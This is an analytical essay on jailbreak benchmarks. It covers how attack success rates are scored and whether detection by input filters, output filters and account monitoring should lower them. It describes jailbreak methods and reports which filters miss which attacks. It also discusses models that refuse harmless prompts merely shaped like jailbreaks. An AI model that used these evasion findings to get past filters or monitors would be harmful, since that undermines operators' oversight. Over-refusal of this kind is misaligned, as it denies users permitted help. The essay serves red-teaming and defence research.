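# Should Attack Detectability Count in Robustness Benchmark Scores?

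## How jailbreak benchmarks score attacks

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give harmful output it would normally refuse to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists methods such as putting the request into a cipher, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, opening with examples of a compliant assistant, and splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Many current models resist most of these methods, but attackers keep finding new ones.

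A jailbreak benchmark fixes a list of harmful requests, a set of models and a way of deciding whether an attack has worked, so that researchers can compare results. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are well-known examples. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR normally doesn't depend on whether a simple filter would have caught the attack, though some researchers think it should.

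### From a harmful request to a percentage

Each item on a benchmark's list is a goal: a plainly worded harmful request, for example for a phishing email. The attack turns the goal into a prompt by adding text to it, rewording it or wrapping it in a story. The model responds. A judge, which may be a person but is more often another model, then decides whether the response counts as harmful for that goal. The verdict is 1 or 0, and the ASR is the average over all goals:

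ASR = goals with a response that the judge marks harmful ÷ all goals tested

Suppose a benchmark has ten goals. The model refuses four of the altered prompts, gives an off-topic answer to one, and gives the harmful answer to five. A good judge counts only those five as successes, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%.

An attack's score depends heavily on the judge. The crudest judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. In this example, it would also have counted the off-topic answer and reported 60%. The gap between judges can be far larger in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 goals each. Attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Hmong scored 96.0% under phrase-matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded how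 specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they inspected only translated the request back into English.

Some automated judges are more accurate. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), three experts labelled jailbreak attempts and agreed with one another about 95% of the time. The two best automated judges matched the experts' majority label in over 90% of cases. But even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison if its errors differ between the systems being compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both truly fail on half of all goals and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

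An ASR counts the goals an attack reaches, and many attacks get several tries at each goal, so the number of tries affects the score. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K independent tries is 1 − 0.99^K, which reaches 98% at 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had one. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests (some of which they considered harmless) to the model Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. A standard ASR gives the same credit for a goal reached on the first try as for one reached on the 392nd, although the two attacks would look very different to anyone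 monitoring the account.

For these reasons, an ASR means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and what defenses are in place. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version with three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of harmful goals from which the benchmark's list is sampled, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise recommends that developers specify their assumptions and the threat actors they are considering. A filter in front of the model is one of these conditions, so two benchmarks with the same goals and judge measure different quantities if only one has a filter.

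### What surrounds a model in use

Researchers often test a bare model, one without any filter or monitor. A deployed system has more parts, usually four in sequence.

| Link | What it does | Part of a standard ASR? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Checks the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful or looks like an attack | No |
| Model | Answers or refuses, depending on its training | Yes |
| Output filter | Checks the response and blocks it if it looks harmful | No |
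| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns in a user's activity, so that the operator can warn, suspend or ban the user | No |

A filter here is any separate check, such as a small classifier or a second large language model, that can block a prompt or a response. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the input filter, the model and the output filter as one nested function, Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. They count an attack as successful only if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the response, and the judge finds the response harmful.

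In the ten-goal example, suppose the input filter flags the prompts behind two of the five harmful answers and the output filter flags one of the other three. The attack then works and gets past every filter on two goals. The ASR is still 50%, and the undetected success rate is 20%.

The fourth link is harder to write as a function because it depends on a user's history and can act days later. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version for a hypothetical developer. Classifiers immediately block harmful prompts and responses and log each incident. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to return under another name. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

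Real services have many of the same parts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during the conversation and can add instructions to steer the model's response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. The company can also terminate accounts, and it summarises many interactions together to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, that flag accounts and conversations for further assessment. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every sort of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of jailbreakers.

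A benchmark with a "No" entry in the table may still measure some of a company's filtering if it queries the company's live service, without separating that filtering from the model's own refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking, describes testing proprietary models at the developers' endpoints and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) locally, without safety classifiers.

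### Two attacks with the same score

The results of Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this omission. Against the model Vicuna-7B, two well-known attacks, GCG and PAIR, each succeeded on 17 of 50 goals, an ASR of 34%, according to the judge that graded specificity and convincingness. GCG uses a mathematical search to find a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) to add to the end of the request, and the string looks like gibberish to a human reader. PAIR has a second language model reword the request over several rounds, and the final prompt is ordinary prose.

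A filter that measures perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model, can detect gibberish. Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of several models and replayed four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR, but the filter was effective only against GCG. An operator using only that filter would therefore be much more vulnerable to the prose attack than to the gibberish one, though a table of attack success rates would show 34% for both.

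The comparison behind the tie is imperfect. PAIR comes out ahead under the study's two other judges, and it could draw up to nine responses per goal, while GCG drew one per finished string. Chouldechova and colleagues also suspect that gibberish strings can confuse a model into rambling answers that judges wrongly mark as successes, which would inflate GCG's success rate. Correcting for all of these problems would make the two success rates more accurate, but neither would include the effect of the filter, because none of the problems involve detection.

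### What people use the scores for

Whether that matters depends on how people use the score. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers routinely cite ASRs as evidence that one attack method beats another, that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a mitigation has worked. People also read ASRs as estimates of danger in use, and these four purposes have rather different requirements.

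Ranking attacks matters mostly to researchers. Those looking for weak spots in a model's training need to know which methods expose them, and a method can do that even if an input filter would have blocked it.

A ranking of models has a wider audience. Artificial Analysis, for example, offers its index to users and decision-makers who are choosing a model. They may want to know about the model alone, perhaps because they plan to build their own filters around it, or about the service as the developer sells it.

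A ranking of defences can hardly leave out detection, since many defences consist only of detection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of leading models, which it defines to include refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors. It ranks them by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Success rate is used as a threshold in that definition, since a jailbreak counts as universal when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

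Estimating danger in use requires the most information. Clymer and colleagues describe what a developer would need for a proper estimate. Experts first assemble harmful requests that represent a particular path to harm. A red team, made up of people with an incentive to break the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered, and the developer plots the number each member gets answered against the time taken. The developer counts account bans as extra time, which is estimated in a separate test. A further model combines these curves with estimates of how long a would-be offender would persist, and compares the expected harm with and without the AI assistant available. An ASR is at best a rough version of one input to this calculation, and it does not measure persistence or what the offender could have done without the assistant.

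### The argument for counting detection

Xin and colleagues think that earlier evaluations, by testing models alone, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. Behind that complaint stands an argument with five premises:

1. Readers take the score as an estimate of danger in use.
2. Systems in use have filters.
3. Filters catch many benchmark attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate.
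4. Attackers cannot cheaply turn a caught attack into an uncaught one.
5. Detection comes in time to prevent the harm.

Therefore, detectable attacks should count for less.

Premise 1 is a claim about how readers interpret scores. The 34% for the gibberish attack is accurate for a bare model under one judge. It misleads only readers who take it for the chance that a member of the public could get harmful help from a product. If nobody reads scores that way, or if a clear label can prevent that misreading, the case for changing the score itself is much weaker.

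Only Premise 2 distinguishes a test of the bare model from a test of the system people use.

Premise 3 includes the word "tolerable" because a filter can catch every attack by flagging everything, which makes the service useless. So a detection rate, the share of attacks that a filter flags at a given setting, has to come with a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Xin and colleagues accordingly matched each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. How much error is tolerable depends partly on scale. Anthropic describes classifiers that must process trillions of tokens while limiting enforcement on harmless content, and at that volume even a low false-positive rate affects many ordinary users.

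Premise 4 is about the attacker. Benchmarks usually replay static attacks, which stay the same whatever defence they meet, but a person whose prompt is blocked can change it. If the change takes a minute and the new prompt works as well as the old one, we can infer little about the danger from the filter having caught the old one. "Cheaply" has to cover skill and time as well as money, and also any drop in the attack's success rate after the change.

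The last premise is about timing, which varies across the defenses in the chain. An input filter acts before the model produces anything, while a ban may come only after the user has read and copied the answer.

The conclusion's "count for less" doesn't specify how much less. Xin and colleagues treat a caught attack as a failed one. A milder version would reduce its weight or report a second number beside the ASR. Since premises 3 to 5 concern particular attacks and filters, the argument might hold for the gibberish string but not for the prose.

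## What makes an attack detectable

Measurements show that the same attack can be much easier to detect on one model than on another, so they don't support reading premise 3 as sorting attacks into detectable and undetectable ones. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed guardrails, the filters and other outside checks that an operator can put around a model. They tested a perplexity filter against GCG, an attack that adds a gibberish string to the request. The filter let through 4% of the attack prompts when protecting Vicuna-13B and 62% when protecting Llama-3-8B. The filter and its threshold were the same both times, but GCG searches for new strings for each model, and the ones it found for Llama-3 evidently looked less improbable.

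The same attack text can be caught or missed depending on which model is being protected and which detector is used. GradSafe, a detector that uses the gradients of the model it protects, missed 60% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the wild when it protected Llama-3, and 99% of the same prompts when it protected Vicuna. Of 315 harmful requests in Bengali, a small classifier called Prompt Guard flagged none, while GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before it judges, flagged 65%.

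Calling an attack detectable means that a particular detector, in a particular setting, flags it at a certain rate. The setting includes the threshold, the model behind the filter, and the data available to the detector, which may be one prompt, an answer, or weeks of an account's activity.

### Five senses of the word

In the oldest sense, an attack is detectable if a person would notice it. Anyone who saw a GCG prompt, for example, would wonder about the gibberish. But usually nobody else sees a chatbot jailbreak, because the attacker both writes the prompt and reads the answer. Whether a person would notice matters more when the user is the victim. *MobileProbe* (2026) tests attacks that plant material for an AI agent to read while it operates someone's phone. Automated metrics measure whether such an attack works, but not whether the phone's owner would spot the planted material, so the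 study adds a blind human evaluation of 20 successful attacks. It also measures how often the owner's original task still finishes normally, since a failed task can alert the owner to the attack.

An attack can also be detectable because its text is statistically unusual, even if no one reads it. A perplexity filter measures how improbable the words are, without needing to know the attacker's goal or method. This makes it easy to apply, but it catches only a narrow range of attacks. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it let through every prompt from the other eight attacks on both models.

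A role-play script telling the model that it has no rules is ordinary English by that measure. But people copy and share such scripts, so a classifier trained on enough of them can recognise their pattern. The classifier Prompt Guard flagged all 1,000 in-the-wild prompts. It flagged at most 6% of the prompts from TAP, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

A detector may instead recognise the harmful content, even when the attacker has disguised it. A request for a phishing email inside a new story has no familiar form, but the text still contains the request. The harmful content may be visible in the prompt, the answer or both. A cipher can hide a request from an input filter, but an output filter can still catch the answer if the model writes it in plain language. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 filtering systems,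 therefore has separate datasets for harmful prompts, harmful answers and jailbreak techniques.

An account's history can also be suspicious even when no single message is. An account that sends the same borderline request 392 times stands out to an operator who keeps logs, even if no filter flags any of the prompts.

An attack can be detectable in any of these senses and still work very well. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares the success rates of detected and undetected attacks in prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks that they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. The detectors therefore caught about the same share of successful attacks as of failed ones. When that happens, the undetected success rate is roughly the attack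 success rate (ASR) multiplied by the share of attacks that the detector misses. Other filters may catch a larger or smaller share of the successful attacks, so a benchmark has to count undetected successes goal by goal.

### Where the demand for invisibility came from

The idea that a proper attack should escape human notice comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers had found that they could change a correctly labelled picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person, yet the classifier gave it a different label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe the rules that grew out of this discovery, which they inferred from well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture x and may add any change δ whose size stays within a small limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier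 gets x + δ wrong. The limit stood in for human perception, so the rules excluded visible attacks entirely rather than giving them a lower score.

Gilmer and colleagues object that the limit is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a picture by one pixel is a large change by this measure, but a person would hardly notice it. Their main objection is about what attackers need. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve and look for a realistic example of each kind.

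| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact resemblance to a given original | None that they found compelling |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector, to viewers who will put up with cropping |
| A normal appearance | Getting past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
| Some payload | Spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
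| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Even in the field's favourite example, an attack doesn't have to be invisible. Many papers describe someone subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over or putting a bag on it.

They do grant that stealth has some value. An attacker whose changes are harder to see may find it easier to deny the attack, or may get to use it for longer before someone detects it. This is a reason to treat stealth as an advantage, but not to make it a condition of success. Co-author Ian Goodfellow adds that research on tiny changes can be useful basic science about neural networks and may matter for security later. Research on jailbreaks that any filter would catch could be defended in a similar way.

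Gilmer and colleagues also point out that the order of moves matters. If the attacker fixes a method before the defender builds a filter, the method produces a recognisable population of inputs, and the defender can train on samples of it. An attacker who designs the attack around an existing filter leaves the defender no such fixed population. A detection rate measured on attacks that predate the filter therefore applies only to the first case.

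Invisibility was even harder to require of attacks on text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that people rarely perceive changes to pixels but easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, which grammar-checking software can also catch. It still calls for practical text attacks to be imperceptible and grammatical. But in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that 38% of the changes made by two leading synonym-swapping attacks introduced grammatical errors. They also found that the field had no shared definition of a successful attack.

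*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) questions whether changes to an attacked text need to go unnoticed. Someone who wants to post an abusive message past a filter has to fool the filter and keep the message abusive, but the message doesn't have to look untouched. The paper therefore treats fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and using few queries as an attacker's primary goals, and small changes and fluent text as secondary ones.

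To test this, Chen and colleagues built a deliberately crude attack from tricks that ordinary users employ, such as misspelling. On a set of hateful and offensive tweets, it fooled the classifier 72% of the time, with about 18 queries per message. TextFooler, a more refined attack that substitutes words, succeeded 10% of the time with about 78 queries, though an older attack that scrambles characters reached 85%. Human raters gave the crude attack 1.98 out of 2 for preserving the meaning of toxic messages, and TextFooler 0.87. The crude messages had worse grammar but were more fluent as measured by perplexity, which Chen and colleagues suspect is because language models are trained on so much informal writing. A perplexity filter can therefore miss tampering that is obvious to a person.

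They make an exception for spam and fake news, which target the reader and so work better when they read naturally. The older view persists in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which calls imperceptibility necessary, and in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences that defines attacks by a maximum imperceptibility threshold.

So for most jailbreaks, a benchmark has little reason to lower an attack's score because a person would find it strange. But these objections don't apply to detection by machines, since Chen and colleagues put fooling the detector at the top of their list. The parallel is limited because the detector in their experiments was itself the system under attack, so every successful attack had evaded it by definition. In a jailbreak benchmark, the system under attack is a language model, and whether there is also a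 detector to evade depends on the threat model.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Most filters give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold usually raises both the detection rate (the share of attacks flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). The table shows an invented filter at three thresholds, applied to a million prompts of which 100 are attacks.

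| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alarms | Real attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 6% | about 60,000 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 1.5% | about 15,000 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 40 |

At the lowest threshold, the filter catches 96 of the 100 attacks, which sounds excellent. It also flags 6% of the other 999,900 prompts, or 59,994 of them. Only about one alarm in 626 is real. If D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and p the share of prompts that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

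pD ÷ (pD + (1 − p)F).

The same filter at the same threshold would look far better on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, where 94% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an AI agent's actions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is a common measure that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

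How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the filter automatically blocks every prompt it flags at the lowest threshold, it blocks 6% of harmless prompts. If people review the alarms instead, they read over 600 prompts for each attack they find. A second filter with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would cut the flagged prompts to 92 attacks and about 3,600 false alarms. But two filters often misclassify the same prompts, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

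However rare attacks are, the invented filter still catches 96% of them at its lowest threshold. Their rarity matters because it limits which thresholds an operator can use in practice. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false-positive rates as low as 0.1% because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreak attempts. At that rate, the invented filter would detect 40% of attacks. Calling an attack "96% detectable" would be misleading if no operator could run the filter at its lowest threshold.

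### Hard cases

A filter's flags carry information only if its detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate. A filter that flags every prompt catches every attack, and one that flags 30% of prompts at random catches about 30% of attacks, but neither distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts. A usable definition of detectability therefore has to fix a tolerable false-positive rate first, then measure the share of an attack's prompts that the filter flags. This standard can be hard to meet. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks when allowed to flag 1% of harmless inputs. Two of them missed over 90% of attacks at their default thresholds, so the definition can't safely rely on those thresholds either.

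Suppose someone wraps a question about baking bread in a well-known role-play jailbreak script. The prompt has the form of a known attack but no harmful content. Waibl and colleagues built prompts like this by applying a range of jailbreak techniques to 100 harmless requests, and they did the same with 620 harmful ones. In their tests of jailbreak detection, general-purpose language models used as filters had a lower median false-positive rate than specialised detectors.

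Whether it is a mistake to flag such a prompt depends on the filter's purpose. The flag is a false alarm for an operator who wants to stop harmful answers, since a bread recipe is harmless, but a correct detection for one who wants to know which users are experimenting with jailbreaks. Benchmark designers have to choose between these purposes before they can label the prompt.

It is also unclear how much weight such prompts deserve. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) supplies 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which are useful for training models not to overreact. But *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) cautions that such test prompts don't represent what users normally ask. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on both kinds of harmless prompt, and the highest false-positive rate was 8.3% on ordinary instructions and 22.1% on instructions that only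 look toxic. Abbasi and colleagues found that changing only the proportion of suspicious-looking harmless sessions moved the share of alarms that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless inputs used to measure it.

The hardest case is a harmful request split into innocent parts. If all the parts are in one prompt, the filter has the information it needs, and detection depends on how it analyses the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the SelfDefend guardrail on an attack that breaks a request into smaller pieces within a prompt. The version that looks for harmful passages let through 59% of the prompts for Llama-3, compared with 13% for the version that first summarises what the user wants.

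If the parts arrive in separate messages, a filter that checks one message at a time may have nothing to find. Checking the whole conversation should help, but the three guardrails that did so were weak against attacks spread over several turns. The strongest such attack, X-Teaming, which adapts as it goes, still succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of them. If the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts or several companies' models, each operator may see too few of them to recognise the request. Because the same attack can be detectable or not depending on how much of it the detector sees, a definition of detectability has to specify whether the detector examines single messages, whole conversations or something broader.

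### Measuring security, efficiency and utility together

A detection rate and a false-positive rate still leave out what a filter costs to run. Wang and colleagues propose to measure three things together, using five metrics:

- Security: the ASR with the guardrail in place, and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail.
- Efficiency: the extra delay, and the extra memory on the graphics processor.
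- Utility: the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.

Like Xin and colleagues, they count a blocked attack as failed. They tested 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks and found that none was best on everything. GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, reduced the average ASR on Llama-3 from 23.7% to 13.5%, the lowest of any configuration, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory.

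To rank the guardrails, they rescale each of the five metrics so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average them. This produces a strange ranking, with GuardReasoner as an input filter in last place, four places below the perplexity filter. The perplexity filter comes ninth even though it let through 95.8% of attacks on average and left the ASR at 23.9%, marginally higher than with no guardrail. It ranks that high because it is fast and almost never interferes with harmless users, but the same would be true of a filter that did nothing.

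The pass rate is also defined inconsistently. For input filters, it is the share of attack prompts that the filter lets through, including those that the model then refuses. For output filters, the reported pass rate is identical to the ASR, so a refusal doesn't count as a pass. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that can filter either prompts or answers, has a pass rate of 70.4% on prompts and 22.5% on answers, but the corresponding ASRs are nearly the same, at 22.7% and 22.5%. Since the pass rate makes up a fifth of the average, output filters get credit for the model's refusals.

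The five separate numbers are more useful than their average, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that the best choice depends on the deployment. For this reason, Waibl and colleagues do not combine their metrics. They point out that a filter that detects 95% of attacks but costs a dollar and takes three seconds per call is no substitute for one that detects 90% but costs a tenth of a cent and takes a tenth of a second.

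## Whether the score describes a model or a deployed system

A filter's error rates and running costs matter to a jailbreak score only if the score describes a system that has a filter. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument for counting detection are that readers take the score as an estimate of danger in use, and that systems in use have filters. The two best-known benchmarks of 2024 were designed mainly to test models. A larger project from 2026 makes no assumption about whether a filter is present.

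### What the 2024 benchmarks score

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models, using 510 harmful behaviours. It divides defences into two levels. A model-level defence changes the model itself, usually by training it to refuse, and a system-level defence adds something outside the model, such as an input or output filter. The paper describes filtering as the most widely used defence in production, but its tests focus on the model level. Researchers had explored few model-level defences beyond ordinary safety training. A jailbroken model can also help a user get past an output filter by encoding its answer, a weakness that only a better model can fix.

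Mazeika and colleagues' formula for attack success rate (ASR) includes the attack, the model and the judge. It has no term for a filter, although their testing pipeline can take a model with a defence attached. The judge counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. The researchers chose this rule to separate a model's skill from its safety training. The rule suits a test of refusals, but it makes the score a poor estimate of danger, even for a model with no filter.

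They also used the benchmark to develop a defence, training a model to refuse attack prompts that they continually updated with GCG, a method that searches for gibberish strings. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time on their model, against 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in the comparison. A perplexity filter in front of both models would probably have lowered both rates and obscured some of the training's effect.

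At least some specialists read HarmBench scores as the benchmark's designers intended. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's main focus as a model's ability to refuse harmful requests under adversarial pressure. This is a much narrower claim than the one premise 1 attributes to readers.

JailbreakBench also starts from the bare model. Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt whose response, taken directly from the model, satisfies the judge. Their three threat models differ in what the attacker can see, and none specifies a filter. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a black-box attacker sees only its responses, and a transfer attacker develops the attack on a different model.

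The benchmark's software includes five optional defences. A researcher can wrap any of them around a supported model and prompt the defended model as if it were undefended. The same judge scores the output, so a blocked attack counts as a failed one. Researchers can also submit their own defences. Chao and colleagues set a standard way to test defences but not to implement attacks, because they expect a good attacker to adapt the attack to each defence.

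To discourage defences that simply refuse everything, Chao and colleagues flag any submission that refuses more than 90% of 100 harmless requests. This is a very loose limit. A filter that blocked 85% of harmless requests would pass without a flag, though no company could sell a service that used it. They may have had little room to be stricter, since Llama 2 refused over 60% of the harmless requests with no defence at all. (Vicuna refused 9%.)

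### The MLCommons benchmark and the Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, treats whatever it tests as a black box. Its threat model assumes an attacker who sends one prompt, sees one response, and knows nothing about what happens in between. The same procedure can therefore score a bare model or a product made up of several models and filters. If a filter blocks the prompt, the judge sees a refusal, and which component produced it doesn't affect the score. But every exchange starts afresh, so the score can't reflect anything an operator might learn from an account's history.

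The benchmark measures each system twice. The researchers first send it 264 seed prompts, which are plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They then rewrite the same seeds with jailbreak techniques and send those. A judge made up of several language models marks a response as violating if it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gives the user material help with it. The Resilience Gap (RG) is the difference between the two conditions:

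RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge rates as acceptable. A system with an NVR of 95% on the plain requests and 80% on the rewritten ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Version 1.0 covers eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by their downloads in the previous month. Three have up to 31 billion parameters and five are larger. The researchers implemented twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, after finding that their judge couldn't properly handle the other. Across all systems and attacks, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The table shows some of the results by kind of harm.

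| Kind of harm | Unsafe responses, plain requests | Unsafe responses, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks did the most damage where the models were best at refusing plain requests, which Maple and colleagues explain by there being more refusal behaviour to bypass. The type of attack mattered even more than the kind of harm. Role-play scripts and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that dictate the structure of the answer 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests.

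These percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would help someone in ordinary use. The researchers kept a seed only if at least two of twelve screening systems gave an unsafe response to it, and then favoured seeds that most of the systems handled safely. The baseline of 11.08% therefore depends partly on this selection.

The judge's errors are another problem. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the violating ones and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the measured unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9%, and it was about half that even under attack. The labelled responses must have been harder to judge than the rest, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published figures. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates and rely on comparisons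 between systems instead.

MLCommons expects systems with guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than models without them, and to do better still when the underlying model is more resilient. Version 1.0 of its benchmark tests neither prediction. It leaves out closed models because the terms of hosted services may prohibit adversarial testing, and because open weights let MLCommons keep its prompts private.

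The first forecast is fairly safe, since a filter that only blocks things can't add harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts. The second depends on how much the model's failures overlap with the filter's. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 attack prompts and model B to 20. Most of A's failures come from familiar role-play scripts, and a filter catches 25 of the 30. B usually refuses those scripts and fails mainly on reworded requests, so the same filter catches only 8 of its 20. With the filter, the system built on A gives 5 harmful answers and the one built on B gives 12, although B is the more resilient model. The second forecast may well be right on average, but a ranking of bare models doesn't guarantee the same ranking of the systems built on them.

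### Systems that seem safer under attack

Three of the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative Resilience Gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models and roughly zero for the five larger ones.

Chance could explain part of this. With 24 seeds and eight systems, the baseline for each kind of harm is calculated from 192 responses, and the 1.56% for violent crimes comes from three of them. For sexual content, the baseline of 20.31% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, larger than the negative gap of 2.64. A single system's baseline is calculated from 264 responses, so at a rate of 10% the standard error would be almost 2 points.

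Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. A system may give a harmless answer because it fails to understand the rewritten prompt, for instance when it can't decode a cipher. The next, more capable version could lose that protection. The judge may also fail to decode a harmful answer and score it as safe. Or the system may have recognised the prompt as a jailbreak.

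In the last case, a model may be reacting to the form of the prompt rather than the request inside it. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is benign. Such a system would refuse the question about baking bread inside a role-play script. It would also look better under attack than at baseline, because it would recognize the jailbreak's form and refuse harmful requests that it might have answered if asked plainly.

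This complicates the distinction between a model and a system, because a model that has learned to reject jailbreaks by their form has something like an input filter in its parameters. Like any filter, it can have false positives, but the benchmark doesn't measure them because every seed is harmful. The 100 harmless requests in JailbreakBench are plainly worded, so they wouldn't reveal these false positives either. Maple and colleagues recommend reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". But an ordinary capability test contains few prompts that look like jailbreaks, so a model could do well on it and still refuse the bread question. A direct test would need harmless requests in jailbreak form, like those Waibl and colleagues built to test filters.

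However, Maple and colleagues think that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features may reduce useful capabilities only slightly. They are considering separate tests for refusals triggered by a prompt's form and those triggered by its harmful content.

The gap also doesn't measure how safe a system is overall. A system that gives unsafe responses 40% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero, but it is much less safe than one that goes from 1% to 11% under attack, a gap of 10 points. MLCommons therefore bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack. Apart from the top grade, which requires a rate of 0.1% or less, the grades compare each system with a fixed reference system, one of the smaller models. If later versions include products with filters, those products will be graded against a system without filters unless MLCommons changes the reference.

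### The case for scoring the bare model

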